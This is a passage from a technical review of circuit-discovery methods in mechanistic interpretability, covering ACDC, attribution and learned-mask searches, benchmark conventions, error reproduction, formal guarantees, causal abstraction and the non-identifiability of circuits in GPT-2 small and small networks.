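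The penalties depend only on the outputs of the circuit and of the rest of the network, so the circuit need not produce its answer in the same way as the intact model. The second penalty can also favor including a component that supports everything the model does, because the rest of the network would perform at chance without it.

### Combining the two directions

Chen and colleagues propose running each search in both directions, corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one. For ACDC, they add the increases in divergence from the two directions and compare the total with the threshold τ. For attribution, they add the two estimates. For learned masks, they train one mask for each direction and average them, because the two goals conflicted when a single mask was trained on both.

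Chen and colleagues also use the two separate results to classify edges. An edge that appears only when they corrupt the clean run belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only when they restore the corrupted run belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the restoring search keeps too few edges, ADDER edges will be missing from its result and look like AND edges. In one check, they compared a corrupting circuit of 100 edges with restoring circuits of 60 to 140 edges. They found the fewest signs of misclassification when the two circuits were about the same size, so they matched sizes in their experiments.

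They tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the Mary and John sentences, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". For each task, they built circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges using ACDC, attribution and learned masks. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a corrupting-only circuit of the same size, as we would expect if the combined circuit included more of the duplicates. The gap was largest for attribution, which misses OR gates entirely. Sufficiency scores hardly changed for ACDC or learned masks but improved clearly for attribution.

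The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits for each setting and calculated the average number of edges on which two circuits differed. The table shows how much this average fell on the Mary and John task when they combined the two directions.

| Method | 100-edge circuits | 1,000-edge circuits | 5,000-edge circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3.4 edges | 21.8 | 127 |
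| Attribution | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Learned masks | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the reductions grow because larger circuits contain more OR gates. But as a share of circuit size, the reduction changes little, going from 3.4% to 2.5% for ACDC and from 8.4% to 10.2% for learned masks. The reductions may grow simply because larger circuits have more edges that can differ.

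Chen and colleagues' own analysis implies that the classification mislabels some edges. When ACDC corrupts a clean run, it keeps only one edge of each OR gate, while the restoring search keeps every edge of the gate. The rule therefore labels the edge found in both results an ADDER edge. The same happens to one edge of each AND gate. Attribution avoids this problem because it finds neither input to an OR gate in the corrupting direction.

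The number of gates of each kind also depends on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while attribution and learned masks found far fewer OR edges. These proportions are therefore weak evidence about how GPT-2 small is organised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because combining the two directions does not generally make circuits more sufficient.

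### How much the measured score depended on the method

In 2024, Miller and colleagues examined what happens when researchers change how they test a circuit they have already found. They list six choices: the unit; whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths; the baseline; the token positions; whether to corrupt or restore; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they surveyed made the same six choices.

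Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from mean-ablating the other heads at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these conditions and obtained scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. With specific token positions, the median was well above 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
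- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions, so the test that best matched their claim was one of those in which the circuit scored higher than the full model.

The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentage was calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores. The middle half of the per-sentence scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

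Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One was supposed to help Pythia 2.8B name which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from an athlete in a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. These resampled activations supplied evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one.

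Miller and colleagues think some of these choices have a correct answer. They argue that researchers should test a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit that specifies positions by ablating at those positions. For the other choices, they often see no clearly correct option.

### What benchmarks have fixed

MIB addresses this problem by holding most of the choices constant. It pairs every input with a fixed altered input, so all methods face the same task. It evaluates each method at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and combines the results into the performance ratio and circuit-model distance described earlier. Researchers submit their circuits for testing on private data, which in the Mary and John task includes names absent from the public data. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These conventions allowed Arora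 and colleagues to replace the gradient calculation rule in two existing attribution methods with their own and compare the results directly.

A fixed convention makes comparisons fair but still favours some methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same attribution method with three different baselines, but the benchmark always evaluates circuits with activations from the altered input.

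| Baseline used in the search | GPT-2 small, Mary and John task: circuit-model distance (lower is better) | Model with a known circuit: accuracy in ranking edges (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the altered input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average activation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Least harmful constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The search that used the same baseline as the evaluation did far better on GPT-2 small, and it beat mean ablation on all eleven combinations of model and task. Yet it did slightly worse at finding the edges of a circuit that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that some of the advantage on the other tasks comes from matching the evaluation's baseline, as we would expect from Miller and colleagues' results.

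Different circuits can also do best on the two summary scores. One attribution method with integrated gradients had a circuit-model distance of 0.03 and a performance ratio of 1.85 on GPT-2 small. No single series of circuits could achieve both, because an average ratio of 1.85 implies an average distance of at least 0.85. The same method therefore gives researchers different circuits depending on whether they want strong performance or a close copy of the model.

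Several newer methods improve how researchers select edges after scoring them. One team in the shared task recalculated the scores on many random samples of the data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. It then reserved a share of the circuit for the most helpful edges and filled the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute effects. This method matched or beat the existing attribution methods on several tasks, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for basic attribution.

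Discarding inconsistent edges removes noise but can also remove part of the mechanism. For example, a head that always favours the first name in the sentence would help when the right answer comes first and hurt when it comes second, so the sign of its average effect would depend on the sample. On every sentence, though, the head would still influence which name the model outputs.

Another team scored whole paths from input to output. On the Mary and John task, its circuits were 0.02 from the model for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The Qwen result was not much better than the 0.72 for random circuits. Isolating single paths is the most specific intervention, but so far it has not worked reliably across models.

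### How biologists look for parts

Philosophers have compared this work to the way life scientists discover mechanisms. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe three activities: dividing a behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assigning each to a part of the system (localisation), and building the system up again from what the researchers have learned (recomposition).

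Their example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers grouped the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families, such as neurons that respond to lines or to curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to see how earlier neurons contributed. They also tested the curve detectors with synthetic images of curves in different colours, to check that they did not just recognise particular curved objects. Finally, they inferred the algorithm of the original circuit, which has about 50,000 parameters, and set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow it. The new curve detectors responded much like the originals.

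Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a system into physical parts, from functional decomposition, which divides its behaviour into operations. Scientists start with a guess about the parts and revise it as they learn what the system does, until the two decompositions fit together.

An automated circuit search leaves out much of what biologists do. It takes its components from the network's architecture and localises the entire behaviour without first dividing it into steps. Researchers usually work out what each head does afterwards. If they cannot find a clear role for a head, nothing in the procedure prompts them to divide the network differently. Wang and colleagues, who searched manually, came closer to biological practice because they assigned functions to groups of heads.

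Kästner and Crook point out that network researchers have the great advantage of being able to perform any intervention precisely and observe all of its consequences. ACDC, for example, can test every edge in a small model, while biologists can rarely test every part of an organism. This makes localisation easier than working out what the components do.

Kästner and Crook also emphasise that scientists should combine several sources of evidence, which protects them from seeing what they expect to see. Circuit researchers do not always do this. If they choose a circuit because it performs well under resampling, then evaluate it with resampling, they use the same kind of evidence twice. Testing the circuit on new sentences can show whether it fits only the old ones, but not whether the intervention itself is flawed. Recomposition would provide more independent evidence because it tests the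 researchers' description of each part.

According to Rabiza, Craver demands that a complete mechanistic explanation leave no gaps or placeholders. Rabiza replies that explanations of neural networks can be mechanism sketches, which deliberately omit some structural details, such as the hardware. A circuit that comes straight from an automated search lacks functional details instead, because its heads are only placeholders until someone works out what they do.

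### Whether a cut-off can measure relevance

Every search needs a rule for how large an effect must be to count. Wang and colleagues called their 2% threshold for backup heads arbitrary, and MIB describes such thresholds as a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses. MIB avoids this choice in its scores by combining results from circuits of many sizes. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, but someone who wants to explain a behaviour still has to choose one circuit.

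Effect sizes depend on how finely we divide the network. Suppose a node contributes 0.8 to the logit difference and receives that contribution equally from two edges. With a cut-off of 0.5, a search over nodes keeps the node, but a search over edges drops both edges because each contributes only 0.4. Effect sizes also depend on the baseline and on which other components are present.

A cut-off is easier to defend if we derive it from the behavior we want to explain. If that behavior is a model ranking "Mary" above "John", we can omit anything that makes no difference to the ranking, even if it slightly changes the logits. Suppose the logit difference is 3 and the contributions of the components simply add up. If we omit 20 components that each contribute 0.1, the difference falls to 1 and the model still prefers "Mary". If we omit 40 of them, it falls to −1 and the model prefers "John". We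 therefore cannot judge from the size of a single effect whether an omission is harmless. The limit has to apply to the combined effect of everything we omit, and it has to hold on each sentence rather than on average, because the model's preference is stronger on some sentences than on others.

This reasoning works only when the behaviour being explained has a clear boundary. For the ranking of two names, the boundary is a logit difference of zero, where the ranking flips. If researchers want to explain the exact size of the logit difference, there is no such boundary, so any cut-off is a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. They can also use a cut-off to exclude effects too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but that is a judgement about the evidence, which more data could reverse.

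Even a well-chosen cutoff for effect size can only justify leaving components out of a circuit, not including them, because a component with a large effect may still be a background condition. For example, a person can't recognize words if their heart stops, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism that recognizes words.

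## Which behaviour, inputs and interventions a circuit must account for

A circuit's scores, like the line between parts and background conditions, depend on what researchers want to explain. Suppose a circuit for the Mary and John sentence lacks a component that raises both names' logits equally, so each logit is 4 lower than in the intact model.

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "the" | Logit of "John" | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference |
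|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 16 | 14 | 13 | 84% | 3 |
| Circuit | 12 | 14 | 9 | 12% | 3 |

A circuit's sufficiency and completeness are defined only once the contrast between outputs is specified. Here, the circuit recovers the whole logit difference between "Mary" and "John", so it is fully sufficient for "Mary rather than John". But it ranks "the" highest, so it is not sufficient for "Mary rather than any other word". The missing component is relevant only to the second contrast, so the circuit's completeness also depends on which contrast is chosen.

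Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small shows a similar split. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored it on the two names alone under mean ablation, its normalised score was 0.956. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared its predictions with the model's over the whole vocabulary, using the KL divergence

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

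where p(w) is the model's probability for word w and q(w) is the circuit's. The hypothetical circuit above has a divergence of about 1.5 over its three words. Wang and colleagues' circuit averaged 5.15. With natural logarithms, this means that the words the model favours typically get less than a hundredth of their original probability.

Part of this contrast comes from the ablations, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso inserted activations from sentences with unrelated names, places and objects, which is harsher than mean ablation. So researchers have to state the inputs and interventions for which the circuit and the model should agree, as well as the contrast.

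### Reproducing a model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues counted 884 sentences out of 100,000 in which GPT-2 small picked the wrong name. A circuit that always picked the right name would reproduce none of these errors but would still agree with the model on 99.1% of the sentences, so an average over all of them would barely reflect this failure.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts that a model gets right and those it gets wrong. For each prompt, the circuit and the model choose the highest-scoring answer from a fixed list, and on an error the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model. They used three groups of tasks:

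- For the Mary and John sentences, GPT-2 small chooses between the two names.
- In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function by choosing the next argument from 14 candidates.
- Six settings from the MIB benchmark cover multiple-choice science questions (with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5) and subtraction (with Llama 3.1).

They tested published circuits found by hand and circuits found by three automated methods: ACDC, attribution with integrated gradients, and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges. The table shows how often each circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences.

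| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation: model right | Mean ablation: model wrong | Resampling: model right | Resampling: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| Attribution | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

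With only two candidate names, a circuit that does not reproduce one of the model's errors has picked the right name. A circuit that chose at random would reproduce half of the errors, so the higher figures under resampling are less impressive than they look.

All three automatic methods tried to match the model's full output distribution, so they did not simply favour right answers. The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well. For Gemma 2 on the harder set of science questions, errors made up 38% of the examples used in the search, but a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the Mary and John task, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

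Models also tend to prefer their wrong answers by only a small margin, so any disturbance can flip them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a right answer that the model preferred by a similar margin. For Llama 3.1 on the harder questions, with 2% of the edges, this pairing lowered agreement on right answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so that circuit did poorly on small margins in general. On the Mary and John task, the gap between right answers and errors remained. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the errors.

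The docstring results were more mixed. Under mean ablation, the attribution circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers. For the manual circuit, resampling shrank the gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors from 41 to 8 percentage points, mostly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap therefore counts in a circuit's favour only if both figures are high.

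Zhang and colleagues looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing by searching 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular kind of token position, and chose 63. On 26,000 new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model's right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. It matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers. Comparable random extensions reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of right answers, reproduced only 20.4%, so the added heads did more than favour the repeated name.

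In one of the recovered errors, the model continues "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In the extended circuit, information from the object word, here "bone", alters the signal that the S-inhibition heads use to direct the name movers away from the repeated name. Replacing that information with the information from "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 recovered errors. When Zhang and colleagues also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. They traced another influence to five first-layer heads that change how the name movers retrieve the right name, and this influence alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

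The object Courtney gave does not affect which name is correct, so an explanation of how the model succeeds can omit it, but an explanation of why the model wrongly outputs "Courtney" must include it.

Zhang and colleagues traced errors for only one circuit and one extension, and they do not claim that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. On a further 5,200 sentences, the extension lost 0.85 percentage points of agreement on right answers, more than the 0.5 points they had allowed. They consider reproducing a model's errors necessary but not sufficient for explaining its behaviour, and a circuit could indeed reach the same wrong answer through a different mechanism.

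Calling it necessary is reasonable if the circuit is meant to explain whatever the model outputs on these sentences. Someone who asks only how the model finds the right name can leave its errors aside, much as a physiologist can explain how a heart pumps without explaining every irregular beat. But they should state that limit, and they can't use the circuit to diagnose the model's errors.

### Failures that an average hides

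A circuit's output can also differ from the model's on inputs that the model gets right. To look for such cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all million pairs.

| Circuit's task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
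|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The year circuit held up best, giving the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. The worst sentences for the Mary and John circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only when the object is romantic. Their data contained only eight objects, so the circuit could do worse on objects they didn't test.

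A bad score comes from a pair of inputs, the original and the corrupted one, and either can cause it. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared the same corrupted input, a function with an argument named "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original function had no such argument. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that the circuit lacks components that matter to the task. It could also be what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the ablation inserts a strong false signal. The pattern with romantic objects is better evidence of a missing component, because it was even clearer in earlier runs that used one fixed corrupted input.

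Random sampling can show how common such failures are. With 1,282 independent pairs, for example, the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. But sampling can't rule out a worse case outside the sample.

### What a guarantee covers

Ruling out the worst case takes a proof about every input in some region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to obtain one with a neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs. The method joins the model and the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier then checks whether any permitted input can push their outputs too far apart. It offers two guarantees:

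- Input robustness: for every input within a distance ε of the chosen examples, the circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance δ of the model's, with the omitted components fixed at one baseline.
- Patching robustness: on the chosen examples, the outputs stay within δ for every set of values that the omitted components could take on inputs from a given region.

The experiments used small image classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and views from a taxiing aircraft. An ordinary search, which checked sampled inputs, found circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole input region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The search with a verifier achieved 100% by construction, with slightly larger circuits. For digits, its circuits averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and the search took about 10 minutes instead of 0.3 seconds. Circuits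 found with zero or mean ablation met the patching guarantee in 33% to 63% of cases.

Patching robustness comes close to Strevens's way of deleting a statement, because it leaves the omitted components' values open within a range. It can also make minimality more meaningful. If the patching region includes the input region, and the network could produce any mixture of the activations, a circuit that meets both guarantees still meets them when components are added. A greedy search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, which rules out leftover pairs that cancel each other. The condition on mixtures is demanding, though, since a network's components usually vary together.

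The regions also contain only slightly altered versions of particular images, so the guarantee does not extend to a new photograph of the same object. Changing "bone" to "snack" is not a small numerical change, so a similar guarantee around one sentence would probably not cover the errors that Zhang and colleagues found. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different worry, which is that a search might return another circuit if the researcher had picked slightly different examples. Their method wraps around any search:

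1. Make 1,000 copies of the example set, dropping each example from each copy with probability p.
2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Keep a component if the search includes it in more than a share τ of the copies, allowing for sampling error. Leave it out otherwise.

If someone then adds, removes or replaces an example, many copies will be unaffected because they lack that example anyway. Anani and colleagues use this to certify the circuit against up to r such edits, where

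r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. Their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1. Larger example sets allow a higher p, and they report values of r up to 59.

Anani and colleagues state that the circuit stays unchanged under these edits, but the formula guarantees only that a component keeps its majority across the copies. Suppose the search includes a component in 96% of the copies, and someone adds an example that makes the search drop that component whenever the example is present. The new example is missing from 60% of the copies, so the component's share falls to 0.6 × 96%, or about 58%. This is still a majority, but it no longer passes the 95% threshold.

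The method does produce smaller circuits. On the Mary and John task, Anani and colleagues matched the perfect accuracy of an attribution circuit while using 13% of GPT-2 small's edges instead of 30%. On a set of photographs that an image classifier got right only 7% of the time, their circuits were right 94% of the time. They conclude that the circuits capture the concept better and leave out spurious cues. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. The circuits also fail to explain what the model does with those photographs, because the model is wrong on 93% of them and circuits that are wrong on only 6% can reproduce at most a small fraction of its errors.

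A search can also return stable results that are wrong. If ACDC always tests two duplicate pathways in the same order, it may drop the same one whichever examples it is run on.

### Matching internal states

All of these tests compare outputs, but two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

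- B₁: do the first two objects match?
- B₂: do the last two objects match?
- C: do B₁ and B₂ have the same answer?

Two networks, adapted from their examples, both give the right answer on every input. Network 1 has one component for B₁ and one for B₂, and compares them. Network 2 also has a component, D₁, that records whether the first pair matches. But its second component, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂.

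An interchange intervention sets a component to the value it would have on a different input. For example, the original input might be circle, circle, star, star, with the value for the first pair taken from a run on circle, triangle, star, star. Researchers make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same result. The operation is resample ablation, with a prediction from the algorithm added.

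| | Are the pairs alike? Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | No |
| Network 1 | Yes | No |
| Network 2 | Yes | Yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. Network 1 scores 100%. If half of all first pairs match, Network 2 scores 50% for swaps of the first pair, because half of those swaps should change nothing.

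An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two always correspond in this way. More formally, there has to be a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

τ(run of the network after i) = run of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. (This τ is unrelated to the thresholds above.) Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs tests only the interventions that change the input. Swaps can create combinations that no input produces, such as two matching circles with an internal record that they differ. Agreement on those combinations is evidence about the steps in between.

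Interchange interventions can therefore test a researcher's description of a component, which an ordinary sufficiency test does not do. Suppose one researcher thinks the S-inhibition heads pass the name movers the name to avoid, and another thinks they pass its position. For the prompt "Mary and John … John", both descriptions predict the output "Mary". The researchers can then run the model on that prompt but replace those heads' activations with the ones from "John and Mary … Mary". If the heads carry the name, the model should avoid "Mary" and output "John". If they carry the position, it should still avoid the second name in the original prompt, "John", and output "Mary".

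### Implementation without a good explanation

The result for Network 2 depends on which variables we look for. On every ordinary run, B₂ is "yes" exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. We can therefore recode the network's state so that "D₁ equals D₂" stands for B₂. To change B₁ alone, we then change D₁ and replace D₂'s rule with one that depends only on the last pair. If we allow such interventions, Network 2 matches the algorithm perfectly.

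Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) generalise this result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can map any network onto any algorithm if they may use any reversible recoding, however complicated. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' non-linear recodings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task in language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. When any reversible recoding is allowed, rival algorithms can also fit the same network equally well.

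Restricting researchers to linear recodings, such as rotating the space of activations, blocks the proof. But it also assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some of it in other ways. They see no principled way to balance a recoding's complexity against its accuracy. However, they found that the recoding needed for perfect accuracy gets simpler as a language model trains, which suggests that complexity is informative.

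Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a strange recoding, but they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. They argue that if someone wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one moment, it is hard to see what more she would need. But researchers almost always want to explain more than that. They have seen only a sample of the system's behaviour, they may want to know how it will change with further training, and most tasks have no precise boundary.

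A good explanation therefore has to support predictions about new cases. Suppose a child passes the test with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she uses the three-step algorithm. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should pass with arrows too, because the arrows only have to set B₂ correctly and the remaining step is the same. If she fails, the algorithm described her behaviour on the original objects but not her general competence. A recoding tailored to the original objects gives no reason to expect either result. Geiger and colleagues also report an experiment in which variables located with linear recodings helped predict how a language model would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two others, and a variant could change the currency.

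This answer makes the choice of recoding a matter of evidence rather than definition. Researchers can fix a recoding on some inputs, then check whether it predicts the effects of swaps on inputs of a new kind. The answer gives no rule for choosing which recodings to test, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and task.

A circuit explanation has to generalise to new inputs even if the network performs badly on them. A network that has memorised its training examples will fail on new ones, and a correct explanation should predict that failure.

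A mistake need not refute the algorithm either. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three steps almost perfectly but treats one pair of different objects as matching. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would fit the network better, but the simpler algorithm may explain more because it lets the researcher locate the mistake in B₂, which took the wrong value while the remaining step worked as usual. Reproducing the error would still matter, since the researcher has to show that the network enters the wrong internal state on that input.

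### Behaviour as evidence about the mechanism

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that studying behaviour is part of finding a mechanism. In the philosophical accounts they draw on, the search usually begins by identifying and describing the phenomenon, and behavioural evidence continues to narrow the possible mechanisms after that. They therefore call it misleading at best to present mechanistic interpretability as an alternative to studying behaviour, as researchers often do because many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. They recommend going beyond benchmark scores to map how a model behaves in unusual cases, look for patterns in its breakdowns, and test for signs that would distinguish one algorithm from another.

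The Mary and John task supports them. Researchers usually describe it in terms of names and their order, so those who averaged over objects had no reason to look for heads that respond to a bone or a necklace. Before anyone searched for a circuit, sorting the model's errors by object might have shown that its performance depends on the object, without any need to examine the network's internals. The behaviour to be explained would then have included this dependence.

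Networks 1 and 2 give the same answer to every input, so no test of their ordinary behaviour could tell them apart, but a single swap does. Williams and colleagues do not deny this limit of behavioural evidence. A study of behaviour could still establish that both networks judge the pairs correctly with every kind of object, and the swap would be hard to interpret without knowing that.

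## When several different circuits pass the same tests

A single swap was enough to tell Networks 1 and 2 apart, but two different explanations of one network can pass all the same tests.

Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Suppose we want to know two numbers, but every measurement gives only their sum, 10. The values 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6, and measuring the sum again will not help. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless, such as which of a neuron's two states to label 0 and which 1.

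A circuit can pass every test without being the only explanation, because the tests compare it with the model, not with other circuits. In the earlier OR network, {A} and {B} each pass the sufficiency test, but a researcher who tests only {A} won't learn that {B} also passes.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every circuit. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including these two:

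- (X₁ OR X₂) AND NOT (X₁ AND X₂)
- (X₁ AND NOT X₂) OR (X₂ AND NOT X₁)

An explanation must state which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways, by finding a circuit first and then interpreting it, and by choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network.

Of all the possible circuits, 85 computed XOR without error when run as separate networks. Each neuron in these circuits can be interpreted as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a low range, which stands for 0, and a high range, which stands for 1. There are often several ways to divide them. For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if only 0 counts as low, but AND if both 0 and 1 do. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

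For the algorithm-first approach, they listed 56 ways to compute XOR and tested two of them by searching for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different placements altogether.

Larger networks had even more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. The count fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four, which suggests that a network with less spare capacity allows fewer explanations.

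These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding an idle neuron to an error-free circuit introduces no errors, so some of the 85 circuits presumably contain others. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two XOR algorithms use different intermediate steps, and both scored perfectly on interchange interventions.

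### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 small

No one can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses Yu and colleagues' learned masks and adds a penalty for edges that belong to an earlier circuit. On the Mary and John sentences, this search found two circuits, each of which always picked the right name when zero ablation removed all edges outside it.

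| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. On the other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. When the search ran 20 times on the Mary and John sentences, the circuits had about 930 edges each and an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

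According to the paper, these circuits are separate mechanisms that are all active when the model runs normally. The bottom row of the table casts doubt on this. If the two circuits were duplicates, the second would still do the task after we removed the first. But removing Circuit 1 leaves 1,193 of Circuit 2's 1,289 edges in place, and the model then does no better than chance. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the network interferes with Circuit 2 once Circuit 1 is gone. Circuit 2 can do the task when the rest of the network is silenced, but this does not show that it does the task independently in the intact model.

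The paper's theoretical argument also does not require duplicates. It approximates a circuit's score as the sum of many small contributions from its edges. A network has so many subsets of edges that some will have almost the same total by coincidence. For example, one edge that contributes 3 has the same effect as two edges contributing 1 and 2. If the model scores the right answer clearly above the alternatives, small differences between these totals do not change the answer.

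The smallest circuit in the paper may succeed for a reason that doesn't apply to the intact model. It has only three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary" in the intact model and lowers its logit. The three-edge circuit removes the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head presumably attends to every word equally. Because "John" occurs twice, the head would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", which is nearly the opposite of what it does in the intact model.

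Other search methods also return more than one circuit. When the researchers changed the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

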